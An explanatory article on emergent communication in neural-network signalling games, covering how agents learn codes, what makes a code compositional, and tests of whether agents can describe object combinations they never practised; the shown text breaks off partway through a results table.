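# Compositional generalisation in emergent communication: can agents describe object-colour combinations they have never seen?

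## The signalling game and how the agents learn

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks develop their own code. Two networks, usually called agents, play a cooperative game that they can win only by passing messages made of symbols that have no meaning when training begins. Researchers took up these games partly to model how human language might have started, and partly to find out when neural networks come to describe the world in reusable pieces. Human language has such pieces, so someone who knows the phrases "red circle" and "blue square" will understand "red square" the first time they hear it.

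A very small world is enough to test whether invented codes allow the same thing. Suppose objects come in three colours (red, blue, green) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). One agent, the speaker, sees an object and sends a message. The other, the listener, has to work out from the message which object the speaker saw. The pair practises on eight of the nine combinations, all except the red square, until it makes no mistakes. The experimenter then shows the speaker the red square for the first time. The speaker might combine its symbols for red and square, and the listener might read both correctly. But the speaker might also send the message it already uses for the red circle, or a string that the listener has never received and answers more or less at random. A perfect record on the eight practised objects is compatible with any of these outcomes.

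### The game and its two forms

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in his 1969 book *Convention*, which explains how arbitrary patterns of behaviour solve coordination problems. *Convention for One* (2026) sets out the smallest version. The world is in state 1 or state 2. The speaker observes the state and sends signal a or signal b. The listener observes only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players receive a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. They always succeed if both use a for state 1 and b for state 2, and they do equally well if both use the reverse.

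*Communication and Representation* (2020) describes the speaker as following a rule from states to signs and the listener as following a rule from signs to acts. The payoff depends only on which act the two rules together produce for each state, so the form of the signs doesn't affect it.

In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey of about ten years of work, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) call the Lewis game by far the most common task in the field. Modern versions replace the single signal with a sequence of symbols and the two states with a larger set of objects. These versions come in two forms.

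In the *referential game*, the listener has to identify a target object from a set of candidates. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical version. The experimenter draws a target and some other objects, the distractors. The speaker sees only the target and sends a message. The listener sees the message and all the candidates, then points to one. Both agents receive 1 if it is the target and 0 otherwise.

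*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) uses a *reconstruction game*, in which the listener reads the message and names every property of the object instead of picking the object from a set of candidates. A round succeeds only if every property is correct.

The choice of game affects what the agents need to say. Suppose the speaker in the nine-object world conveys colour but never shape. In a referential game with one distractor, the distractor has a different colour six times out of eight, and the listener picks correctly. In the other two cases it guesses and is right half the time, so the pair succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time overall. In the reconstruction game, the same speaker leaves the listener to guess among three shapes, and the pair succeeds one time in three. Adding distractors to the referential game lowers its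 score, which also falls to one in three when all nine objects are in the line-up. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats the two games as ends of one spectrum, on which the referential game becomes the reconstruction game once the candidates include every possible object.

### Nine objects and nine messages

An *object* is a combination of *values*, one for each *attribute*. In the small world, colour and shape are attributes, and red and square are values. A *symbol* is a single discrete token, and here there are three, written A, B and C. A *message* is a sequence of symbols, here always two, such as BA. The *code* is the mapping from objects to messages that the speaker uses after training.

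*Channel capacity* is the number of distinct messages available, which is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. Three symbols in two places give 3² = 9 messages, from AA to CC, one for each object. Messages of length one would give only three, so objects would have to share messages, while length three would give 27, most of which would go unused.

There are 362,880 ways to assign nine messages to nine objects, one each. Every one of these codes earns full reward in either game if the listener knows it. Only 72 of them, about one in five thousand, reserve one position in the message for colour and the other for shape. So if agents end up with an orderly code, the reward for getting practised objects right cannot be the whole reason.

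The small world is convenient to analyse because it has exactly as many possible messages as objects, but real networks seem to need more messages than objects. Chaabouni and colleagues tried vocabularies of 5 to 100 symbols and messages of three to eight symbols. In their settings with at least 625 objects, the smallest number of possible messages at which training succeeded was on average 5.9 times the number of objects, though this ratio varied widely between settings. None of their agents developed the most compact code possible.

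### Learning from reward

At first, both the speaker's symbols and the listener's answers are close to random. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes messages as gaining meaning only through repeated trials and the adjustments that follow them.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network. It computes how a small change in each weight (each adjustable number in the network) would change the final error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't work for the speaker because it sends discrete symbols. The speaker computes a score for A, B and C and sends one of them. A slight change in a weight changes the scores slightly, but the speaker nearly always sends the same symbol, so the listener's error stays the same. When the symbol does switch, say from A to B, the error jumps.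 Because the error is flat except at these jumps, its slope can't be used to work out how to adjust the speaker's weights.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams (1992) set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gets round the problem by never asking for that slope. The speaker chooses its symbols at random according to its current probabilities, the pair plays the round, and whatever the speaker happened to do becomes more probable if the reward was better than usual and less probable if it was worse. For each weight w the change is

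Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ log π(s | o) / ∂w

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, typically a running average of past rewards. π(s | o) is the probability the speaker gave to the symbol it sent, s, when it saw object o. The last factor measures how strongly increasing w would raise that probability. Williams proved that these changes, averaged over many rounds, point in a direction that increases expected reward.

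The simplest possible speaker has one weight from each value, such as blue or circle, to each symbol. When it sees a blue circle, its score for B in the first place of the message is the weight from blue to B plus the weight from circle to B. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores for the three symbols into probabilities. All weights start at zero, so each symbol starts with a probability of one third.

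The speaker sees a blue circle and randomly draws B as its first symbol and A as its second. The listener receives BA, which means nothing to it, and guesses "blue circle", which had a one in nine chance of being right. The reward is 1 and the baseline is 1/9, the average reward for blind guessing, so r − b is 8/9. Here α is ½, which is far too large for real training but makes the effect visible. The weights from blue to B and from circle to B each rise by ½ × 8/9 × 2/3, or about 0.30, and the weights from blue and circle to A and C each fall by half as much. The next time a blue circle appears, the speaker will open with B 55 per cent of the time instead of 33.

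If the listener had guessed wrong, r − b would have been −1/9 and the probability of B would have fallen to 31 per cent. Wrong guesses are eight times as common as right ones at this stage, but each changes the score by an eighth as much, so on average the score stays the same. It takes a lucky round to break the tie, and that round also changes the listener, making "blue circle" a more probable answer to BA. From then on, BA for a blue circle succeeds more often than one time in nine, which reinforces the pairing further. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes the rule in much these terms, as making informative exchanges more probable and poor ones less so. It also points out that every symbol in an exchange receives the same reward. The update therefore doesn't distinguish symbols that helped the listener from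 those that didn't.

The lucky round also changed how the speaker treats objects that did not appear in it. A blue square shares the weights from blue, and a red circle shares the weights from circle, so for each of them the chance of getting a B in first place has risen to 44 per cent. The red square shares neither and stays at 33 per cent, but rounds with red circles and blue squares will change the weights it depends on. Sharing weights in this way means that practice on some combinations can prepare an agent for others. It can also cause confusion, because after this one round B is as close to meaning "circle" as "blue". The speakers in actual experiments are more complex. Chaabouni and colleagues use recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, with 500 internal units, and such a network can learn a separate response to the blue circle as a whole.

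Many experiments give the listener more to go on than the reward. In the reconstruction games of Chaabouni and colleagues, only the speaker learns by REINFORCE. The listener's answer comes after the last discrete choice, so ordinary gradient descent works for it, and it trains against the correct object in every round, including the rounds it gets wrong. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, use the same division of labour and derive what a perfect listener would do with a given speaker. On receiving message m, it would give object o the probability

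p(o) × π(m | o) / Σ p(o′) × π(m | o′)

where p(o) is how often the object comes up, π(m | o) is how often the speaker sends m for it, and the sum runs over all objects. This is Bayes' rule: the listener asks which objects tend to produce this message.

The red square is not among the eight practised objects, so its p(o) in the formula is 0. For any message that the speaker used in practice, the perfect listener therefore rules out the red square. For a message that the speaker never used, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so training does not determine the answer. The training objective thus never requires the listener to answer "red square" to any message. If the listener does so anyway, the reason must be its architecture and the way its weights are shared between objects. The listener of Chaabouni and colleagues, for instance, produces one set of probabilities for each attribute,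 so it can answer "red" and "square" together even though it has never had to.

REINFORCE is noisy. A single round gives the speaker very little information, as the example suggests, and learning can be slow. The main alternative is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, from Jang, Gu and Poole's *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which adds random noise to the speaker's scores and sends the top-scoring symbol as usual. When the error travels back, the calculation replaces the sent symbol with a smooth mixture of all the symbols, so the listener's error yields an approximate gradient for the speaker's weights. Bailey and colleagues report that this can produce compositional codes faster, but that it makes the two agents look like parts of one large network, which is awkward for modelling animals or people. They find that neither method clearly produces better-structured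 codes.

### Attribute vectors and pixels

So far the speaker has received *symbolic input*, in which the experimenter has already divided the object into colour and shape. In the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, each attribute is given as its own list of zeros with a single one in it. For example, if red is 1 0 0 and square is 0 1 0, the red square is 1 0 0 0 1 0. The agents only have to preserve this division. With *pixel input*, the speaker receives an image in which nothing separates colour from shape, or either of them from the object's position or the floor's colour, so the agents have to discover the attributes before they can name them.

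Lazaridou and colleagues tried both with the same game and the same learning rule. For the pixel version, they generated images of single objects in eight colours and five shapes. With 19 distractors, the agents identified the target in 93.6 per cent of test rounds, and their messages described the object's position in the picture. In another variant, they used one distractor, showed the two agents the target in different positions, and balanced the numbers of colours and shapes, which left five colours. Accuracy was 89.9 per cent, and the speaker used only five messages, one for each colour, and ignored shape.

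That score is almost exactly what ignoring shape should produce. If the distractor shares the target's colour one time in five and the listener then guesses, it will be right 90 per cent of the time. The pair had learned to communicate only colour and had little to gain from a better code. Shape was also harder to recover from the speaker's internal representation of the image. When the researchers fitted a simple classifier to that representation, it recovered the colour in 82 per cent of cases and the shape in 47. An agent like this would fail on an unseen red square because it has no symbol for square, so the failure would not show whether it can recombine the symbols it has.

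The same kind of agents did somewhat better at giving similar messages to similar objects when their input was symbolic (attribute vectors) instead of pixels. Topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are, ranged from 0.13 to 0.26 with attribute vectors and from 0.006 to 0.13 with pixels. The comparison is loose because the objects also differed (the symbolic study used everyday concepts such as cats and sofas). Still, success with attribute vectors is weaker evidence than it looks about agents that have to find the attributes themselves.

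### Why the agents start with no language

Language models can play these games as well. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two language-model agents communicate about eight objects, which are red or blue, circle or square, and small or large, with four candidates in each round. But language models have been trained on text in which "red" and "square" are separate words that combine freely. If a model recombines its symbols for a red square, it may be carrying over what it learned from that text. Bailey and colleagues give this as the main scientific reason for using agents with no prior training. Any structure in those agents' messages must come from the game, the input, the networks or the way they learn, and an experimenter can vary each of these in turn.

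The drawback is that most of the speakers in Bailey and colleagues' survey are small, with fewer than about six million parameters, few enough for a desktop computer. The researchers caution that nobody yet knows how many of the findings would hold in much larger networks.

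## What makes a code compositional

English speakers can work out a new phrase like "red square" because they know what each word means and how an adjective combines with a noun. The general idea is the *principle of compositionality*: the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives a formal version that goes back to the logician Richard Montague. Take any rule F that builds an expression out of parts e₁ to eₖ, and let m(e) stand for the meaning of e. A language is compositional if every such rule has a matching function G for which

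m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

For "red square", F places one word before the other and G picks out the things that are both red and square. Since G works only on meanings, replacing a word with a synonym cannot change the phrase's meaning.

### Unknown parts and unknown meanings

Linguists who apply the principle of compositionality to English already know the words and much of the grammar. Researchers who study an invented code know neither, as Chaabouni and colleagues point out. The principle doesn't help them find the code's parts. Even in English, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, a linguist may treat "a lot of" as a single frozen unit or break it into smaller ones.

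A symbol in an invented code can work like a word or like a letter. To illustrate their measurements, Chaabouni and colleagues wrote a miniature code by hand in which the first two symbols together name one attribute, whose four values are written 00, 01, 20 and 21. Each symbol alone narrows the attribute to two values, and the pair identifies one. All human languages similarly build words out of sounds that mean nothing by themselves. In one test, Bailey and colleagues found that invented codes don't do this by default, which makes it more reasonable to analyse them symbol by symbol.

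Researchers also have to guess what the messages mean, and they usually assume that agents who succeed at the game are communicating about the attributes the experimenter had in mind. This assumption can be false when the agents see images, as it was for the agents in the previous section that described where an object stood in the picture.

Compositionality also differs from *productivity*, the capacity to make many messages out of few parts, although according to Bailey and colleagues some researchers put productivity at the centre of their definition. Compositionality concerns how messages get their meanings, and a productive code can lack it. Ten digits can make ten million seven-digit telephone numbers, for example, but nobody can work out a stranger's number from other people's numbers. Philosophers do infer compositionality from productivity, arguing that the best explanation for how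 people understand endless new sentences is that they compute the meanings from the parts. But that argument starts from speakers who demonstrably understand new sentences, and whether artificial agents can do so is in doubt.

### Three codes for nine objects

In a *positional code*, each position in the message encodes one attribute. Here the first symbol gives the colour, the second gives the shape, and both positions use the same three symbols.

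| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | AA | AB | AC |
| blue | BA | BB | BC |
| green | CA | CB | CC |

Suppose the speaker and listener have never practised the red square. Their messages for the red circle and the red triangle both begin with A, and their messages for the blue and green squares both end in B. The speaker can therefore send AB for the red square and the listener can decode it, although neither has seen that message before.

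In a *free-order code*, each symbol names the same value in any position. Three colours and three shapes therefore need six symbols, because if one symbol could mean either blue or square, a listener couldn't use its position to tell which was meant. Here A, B and C name the colours, and D, E and F name the shapes.

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | AD or DA | AE or EA | AF or FA |
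| blue | BD or DB | BE or EB | BF or FB |
| green | CD or DC | CE or EC | CF or FC |

The message for the missing red square is AE or EA. Six symbols in two positions give 36 possible messages, but only 18 of them describe an object in this world. The other 18 combine two colour symbols or two shape symbols.

In a *holistic code*, each object has its own message, and the parts of a message have no meaning on their own. This example assigns the nine messages of the positional code to the objects at random.

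| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | BC | CC | AB |
| blue | AA | CB | BA |
| green | CA | AC | BB |

The message for the red square happens to be CC, which cannot be predicted from the other eight messages. B occurs in both of the other red messages and C in both of the other square messages, which might suggest BC or CB, but the pair already uses those for the red circle and the blue square.

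An agent could still find CC by elimination, since it is the only message left. But this works only because the world is small and the experimenter has held back only one object. With two missing objects, there would be two spare messages and no way to tell which belongs to which object. Elimination fails even for one missing object when the channel has more messages than objects, as has been necessary in practice for large worlds. Training also doesn't reward a speaker for saving an unused message for an object it has never seen.

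The positional code also requires an agent to learn only six facts, one per value, instead of nine. The difference grows quickly with the number of values. With two attributes of 100 values each, 200 facts cover 10,000 objects.

### Why reward does not pick out the orderly codes

Only 72 of the 362,880 possible codes (9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1), or one in 5,040, are positional. Three choices determine a positional code: which place carries colour (2 ways), which symbol stands for which colour (6 ways) and which symbol stands for which shape (6 ways). This gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 codes.

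Orderly codes are even rarer with more symbols. With six symbols, there are about 34 trillion ways to give the nine objects different messages. If the speaker always uses the same symbol order for a given object, 368,640 of these are free-order codes, or about one in 93 million.

All these codes earn the same reward, since the reward doesn't depend on the form of the messages. If we shuffle the nine messages of a pair with a perfect positional code in any way, and the listener undoes the shuffle before answering, the answers and the reward stay the same. Such shuffles can produce all 362,880 codes.

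Leaving out the red square doesn't make the reward favour a compositional code. There are still 362,880 ways to give the remaining eight objects different messages from a stock of nine, and all of them earn full reward on those eight.

A pair that uses a positional code for the eight practised objects may not extend it to the ninth, the red square. If the speaker learned the eight messages as a list, it could send anything for the red square. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes *process compositionality*, in which speakers actually compute the whole from the parts, from *state compositionality*, in which an observer can analyse the expressions that way but makes no claim about what the speakers do. Eight messages that fit a positional code are evidence only of state compositionality.

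### A definition that is too easy to satisfy

Without some limit on what counts as a meaning, the holistic code also satisfies the formal principle. Suppose the meaning of a symbol in a given place is the set of objects whose messages have that symbol there. In the holistic code above, B in first place then means "red circle, blue triangle or green triangle", and C in second place means "red circle, red square or green square". Only the red circle is in both sets, and its message is BC. The same method works for every message in all 362,880 codes.

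Logicians have proved much more general results of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janssen showed in 1983 that one can make practically any assignment of meanings compositional by changing the rules that build the expressions. Zadrozny showed in 1994 that one can also do so by replacing the meanings with new ones that encode the old. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) similarly argue that any invented code can count as compositional if the function that combines the parts can be anything.

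In the holistic code, one can't know in advance what the parts of a message mean. To find out whether the red square belongs to the set for "C in second place", one has to look up the message for the red square. The positional code has a milder form of this problem. After practice on eight objects, the agents have seen A in first place only with red circles and red triangles, so A could mean either "red" or "red circle or red triangle". To describe a red square, they have to treat it as meaning "red".

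### Synonyms, homonyms and other hard cases

Natural languages seldom pair one word with one meaning, so a useful definition has to allow for exceptions such as *synonyms*, which are different expressions with the same meaning. Suppose the positional code gains a symbol D as a second way to say red, so that the red circle is AA or DA. The code is still compositional, because either symbol contributes the same value to any message, and the red square also has two names. The case is less clear if the speaker always uses A for red circles and D for red triangles. D then carries information about shape as well as colour, and the speaker has no precedent for choosing between A and D for a red square.

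*Homonyms* are identical expressions with different meanings, like the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. All three symbols in the positional code are homonyms. For example, B means blue in first place and square in second. This does no harm if "B in first place" and "B in second place" count as separate parts. But if a symbol means both red and green in the same place, its position doesn't distinguish the two meanings. This is a collision, and it loses information.

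Some symbols name no value. Korbak and colleagues describe a code for a world with only two shapes, boxes and circles. In this code, x stands for boxes and ! for "not", so a blue box is ax and a blue circle is a!x. No set of objects could be the meaning of !, because it only reverses the meaning of the symbol after it. The principle allows for this because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sign can have no meaning of its own and still contribute to the whole, as "and" and "or" do in some formal languages. Agents who know that bx is a red box could describe their first red circle as b!x. Steinert-Threlkeld (2016), in *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World*, found that simple reinforcement learners had no trouble with a word of this kind once they knew what the other signals meant.

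In an *entangled code*, a symbol's contribution depends on the other symbols or on several attributes at once. Korbak and colleagues use an example from Kharitonov and Baroni that also works for the nine objects. The colours are numbered red 0, blue 1 and green 2, and the shapes circle 0, square 1 and triangle 2. The first symbol encodes colour minus shape and the second encodes colour plus shape. Counting wraps from 2 back to 0, and A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2. For the red square, 0 − 1 wraps round to 2 and 0 + 1 is 1, so the message is CB. The nine objects all get different messages, but no symbol stands for a particular colour or shape. For instance, an A in first place fits the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle.

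The rule is perfectly regular, and it gives the red square a message even if the agents have never practised describing it. It is a positional code if one describes the objects by the sum and difference of their colour and shape values instead of by colour and shape themselves. Bailey and colleagues quote Kuciński and colleagues, who point out that one has to say which features a code is compositional with respect to. Colour and shape are the obvious choice for agents whose input already lists them separately, but the choice is much less obvious for agents that see pixels.

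The codes that networks develop can be messier than any of these. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed one that used three-symbol messages to describe two attributes of 100 values each (here called colour and shape). The last symbol mostly encoded colour. When the researchers kept it in place and shuffled the other symbols between messages, the listener still named the colour correctly 89 per cent of the time. The middle symbol mostly encoded shape, with 68 per cent accuracy in the same test. But the speaker used only 98 different symbols in last place and 96 in the middle, too few to distinguish 100 values. The first symbol resolved the ambiguous cases for both attributes. Alone, it gave only 1 per cent accuracy for colour and 3 per cent for shape, but combining it with the last symbol raised colour accuracy to 100 per cent, and combining it with the middle symbol did the same for shape.

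Two of the three positions in this code work much as they would in a positional code, so it would be odd to call it holistic. But it isn't fully positional, because the opening symbol means little until one knows the others. Under the linguists' principle, a code is either compositional or not, but Chaabouni and colleagues argue that comparing invented codes requires degrees of compositionality. They add that human languages are also full of ambiguous words, and that the rest of the phrase usually makes their meaning clear.

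### Trivial and non-trivial compositionality

The meaning of "red square" is the overlap between red things and squares. Korbak and colleagues call a code *trivially compositional* if it combines meanings by overlap alone, and *non-trivially compositional* if it needs a more complex function. "Good cook" is non-trivial because "good" here means good at cooking, and it would mean something different in "good climber". Negation is also non-trivial, because one part operates on another.

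Some philosophers think that overlap barely counts as compositional, because each part is just a separate statement. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, mentions this view but still counts overlap as compositional, and points out that, as with richer forms, a listener who understands only one part still learns something. For example, a listener who understands "red" but misses the shape can rule out everything blue or green.

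The boundary between the two kinds depends on what counts as a part. Korbak and colleagues class a positional code that reuses its symbols as non-trivial because the order of the symbols matters. But if the parts are "A in first place" and "B in second place", the meaning of AB is just the overlap of their meanings, which makes the code trivial. Bailey and colleagues call their definition of compositionality unconventional because it can include codes whose symbols have no meaning of their own. *Understanding "Compositionality" in Research on Language Emergence* traces such disagreements to a series of small shifts in the term's definition since it came into use outside the philosophy of language.

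The games in the previous section require only overlap. *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) proves that assumptions common in earlier models guarantee trivial composition. *Paying Attention to Function Words* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) summarises the result: if success means recovering a target from a fixed set of states, the listener in effect joins the parts of a message with "and". The calculation with BC above gives an idea of why. Agents that pass the red-square test have therefore shown that they can combine meanings by overlap, but we don't yet know whether they could learn to use a word like "not" or "biggest".

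To get beyond overlap, Steinert-Threlkeld designed a game in which the candidates change from round to round. The objects differ in properties such as size and shade, and the target always has the most or the least of some property. The speaker sends two symbols, ideally one that names the property and one that means "most" or "least". "Most" could not mean a fixed set of objects, because the biggest circle in one round may be the smallest in the next.

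In Steinert-Threlkeld's experiment with two properties and an ordinary neural network as listener, the agents succeeded in 98.5 per cent of new rounds, but neither symbol came to mean "most". The speaker changed both symbols when the target went from the biggest object to the smallest. Steinert-Threlkeld then tried a listener that used one symbol to choose a property and compared the objects on that property alone. The agents did about as well, at 96.4 per cent, but now one symbol named the property and the other meant "most" or "least". The word for "most" thus depended a good deal on the design of the second listener, which already separated these two steps. With three properties, both kinds of listener did much worse, at 73 and 70 per cent.

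## Testing agents on combinations they have not seen

Agents can score perfectly in training without recombining their symbols, so researchers train them on some combinations and test them on the rest. In 1998 John Batali had twenty small neural networks develop a code for 100 meanings, each combining one of ten subjects (such as "you" or "they") with one of ten predicates (such as "tired" or "hungry"). Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas (2018), in *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input*, report that Batali also ran the training with ten meanings left out, among which each subject and each predicate appeared once. The networks still understood one another when tested on these meanings, although their messages followed the pattern of the code less closely.

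### What makes a combination new

The test, which researchers often call a zero-shot test, needs a set of practised objects and a separate set of test objects. Every value must occur somewhere among the practised objects, because an agent that has never met a square has no symbol for it and so nothing to recombine. Write S(o) for the message that the speaker sends for object o, and L(m) for the object that the listener chooses when it receives message m. The pair succeeds on a test object u if

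L(S(u)) = u

and its score is the share of test objects for which this holds.

Seeing every colour and shape at least once in training is not enough for agents to learn to separate the two properties. Suppose the pair practises only with the red circle, the blue square and the green triangle. All six values occur, but each colour always appears with the same shape, so the agents could treat "red" and "circle" as a single property. They have no reason to separate the two until red appears with a second shape or circle with a second colour.

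Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, avoids this problem by spreading the withheld combinations evenly. The objects are balls with five levels of elasticity and five of friction, which makes a table of 25 combinations. Kaszyński withholds five, with one in each row and each column, so every level still appears in training with four levels of the other property. In the nine-object world, the same pattern would withhold the red square, the blue triangle and the green circle. Each colour would still appear with two shapes, and each shape with two colours.

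### Which agent fails

Suppose a pair of agents uses the positional code from the previous section, in which the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, and has practised every combination except the red square. The right message for the red square is AB. If the listener answers "red circle", the speaker may have sent AA, the practised message for the red circle, or the speaker may have sent AB and the listener misread it, which would give the same score.

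Researchers can separate the speaker's performance from the listener's by testing each agent alone. To test the listener, they send it the message that the code predicts for an unseen combination. To test the speaker, they compare its message with that prediction. Both tests require a code that a person can decipher. Without one, researchers can still keep the trained speaker fixed and train a new listener on its messages, as Chaabouni and colleagues did. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) points out that this separates how well an existing pair generalises from how easily another learner picks up its code.

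The listener's task is harder in a reconstruction game than in a referential game, because it has to produce "red" and "square" together for the first time. In a referential game, understanding half the message may be enough to pick the right object.

### A dialogue about 64 objects

Kottur and colleagues ran one of the best-known tests of this kind. Their objects have a colour, a shape and a style (such as dotted or filled), with four possible values each, which makes 64 objects. In their game the listener sends symbols too. Only the listener knows the task, such as finding out the object's shape and colour. In each of two rounds, the listener sends one symbol, which acts as a question, and the speaker replies with one symbol. After the second round, the listener names the two values. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if both values are right and −10 otherwise.

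The researchers trained the agents on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest. In all three settings, the agents got every practised object right, but the results on unseen objects were very different.

| Question symbols | Reply symbols | Speaker remembers the first round | Both values right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
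| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

A listener guessing at random would get both values right one time in 16 (6.25 per cent) and at least one right seven times in 16 (about 44 per cent).

When each agent had 64 symbols, the speaker mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies together as an entry in a codebook. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant the red filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. Two replies can form 4,096 pairs, which is more than enough for such duplicates. But this kind of codebook has no entries for objects that the agents have never practised.

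The score of 25.6 per cent is well above guessing, but agents could reach it without any recombination. Suppose the speaker sends the message it learned for a practised object that shares two of the three values with the new one. The listener will then get both of the values a task asks for right in a third of the tasks, and at least one right in all of them. The actual scores were lower.

In the second setting, the listener had enough symbols to use one for each attribute, and the speaker had enough to use one for each value, but the agents did not use them that way. The listener encoded its whole task in the first question, using X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style. The speaker then had to convey one of 16 pairs of values, and it used its two replies jointly, so the second could not be interpreted without the first. Kottur and colleagues call this strategy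 set partitioning. The same reply symbol stood for different values in different tasks.

In the third setting, the researchers cut the speaker's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The listener used X to ask for the colour, Y for the shape and Z for the style, and the speaker answered each question consistently. To find the shape and colour of a red filled square, the listener sent Y and received 2, which meant square, then sent X and received 4, which meant red.

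Counting the possible replies shows why these restrictions had such a strong effect. A speaker without memory cannot tell the first round from the second, so it always gives the same reply to the same question about the same object. Two replies from four symbols make 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of colour and shape. If a reply also varied with style, some pair would take up at least two combinations, leaving too few for the other pairs. So when the task is colour and shape, the replies cannot depend on style.

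Each task also needs two different questions, because asking the same one twice brings no new information. Three questions make only three pairs, one for each pair of attributes, so every question has to serve in two kinds of task. X, for instance, serves for colour and shape and also for colour and style. The replies to X cannot depend on style because of the first task, or on shape because of the second, so they can depend only on colour. (This assumes that the listener chooses both questions from the task alone, as it did in the code that Kottur and colleagues print.)

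In this game, unlike the nine-object one, the agents practically need a compositional code to earn full reward on the practised objects, but they still failed on a quarter of the test questions. Kottur and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the speaker, which gave wrong answers to the right questions. They suspect the problem is in the part of the speaker's network that encodes the object, because it had not been trained on these combinations. A compositional code for the practised objects was therefore not enough, since the speaker also had to recognise red, for example, in an object that was new to it.

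### Withholding pairs instead of objects

The percentages that Kottur and colleagues report are consistent with 78 test questions, six for each of thirteen objects. If so, the first two settings differ by only ten answers. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, object that Kottur and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs or choices of test objects. When they ran the experiment themselves, they found that this variation was significant.

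Their second objection is that when test objects are chosen at random, agents could pass the test without having separated the attributes. Suppose the agents have one symbol for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled", but none for red, triangle or filled alone. They could still describe an unseen red filled triangle by combining the two symbols.

The problem is worse because each task in this game involves only two attributes. Even if the red filled triangle is new, the agents have almost certainly practised with red triangles in other styles. Withholding thirteen of the 64 objects at random has only about a one in twenty chance of removing even one pair of values from training. So a speaker with a fixed message for each pair of values could answer nearly every test question correctly, even if it had no symbol for red.

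This also casts doubt on Kottur and colleagues' explanation for the second setting. They say that set partitioning fails on unseen combinations of values, but the agents had practised nearly all the pairs in the test. More likely, the speaker's replies also depended on the third attribute, which was irrelevant to the task, so the agents made errors when that attribute had a new value.

Cogswell and colleagues instead withhold whole pairs of attribute values. For example, they remove every object that is both green and dotted, whatever its shape. This is much closer to the red-square test, in which the agents have never seen a red square of any kind. The researchers train each version 16 times, with four random starting points for each of four splits.

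Accuracy was much lower on this split than on the random one. The reported baseline accuracy for both values was 13 per cent, about twice the rate for guessing. Repeatedly replacing agents with new ones during training raised it to 46 per cent in the best case.

Kottur and colleagues had shrunk the vocabulary and removed the memory together, and the new experiments also tested these changes separately. Combining them still worked best, but for a single pair of agents, removing the memory made no difference. So a restriction may have little effect in practice even if it rules out other codes in principle. The comparison isn't exact because Cogswell and colleagues trained for a fixed time instead of stopping at 100 per cent accuracy, and didn't give the agents extra practice on objects they had got wrong.

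### Colours and shapes from images

In both experiments the agents received the attributes as separate inputs. Choi and colleagues instead gave their agents images of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, with 100 images of each of the 40 combinations showing the object in different positions. The speaker described its image, and the listener had to decide whether its own image showed the same kind of object.

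The agents learned by the obverter technique rather than REINFORCE. Each agent used one network for both speaking and listening. To build a message, the speaker tested each of the five symbols as the next one and kept the symbol that made its own network most confident that the message matched its image. It added symbols until its confidence passed 0.95 or the message reached 20 symbols. Only the listener then updated its weights, using the correct answer, and the agents took turns in each role. Batali's networks had used a version of this technique.

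Choi and colleagues withheld five objects from training: the blue box, red sphere, white cylinder, grey capsule and yellow ellipsoid. The agents developed a partly regular code. Messages for green objects began with six e's for a box, five for a cylinder, four for a sphere, three for a capsule and two for an ellipsoid, and ended in e or a. Messages for blue objects had one more e before the ending than those for green objects of the same shape. A blue box should therefore get seven e's and an ending, and the agents used that message even though they had never trained on a blue box.

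The rule worked less well for some other colours. For red objects, the agents used four fewer e's than usual for the shape. This left none for a sphere, so they described the unseen red sphere with only an ending, e or ea, which was also their message for the grey sphere.

The table shows the most common messages for the five unseen objects and how often the listener judged correctly. In the first two accuracy columns, one agent saw the unseen object and the other saw each of the 40 kinds of object ten times. In the last column, both agents saw the unseen object in ten trials.

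| Unseen object | Message | Speaker sees it | Listener sees it | Both see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue box | eight or nine e's | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| red sphere | e or ea | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
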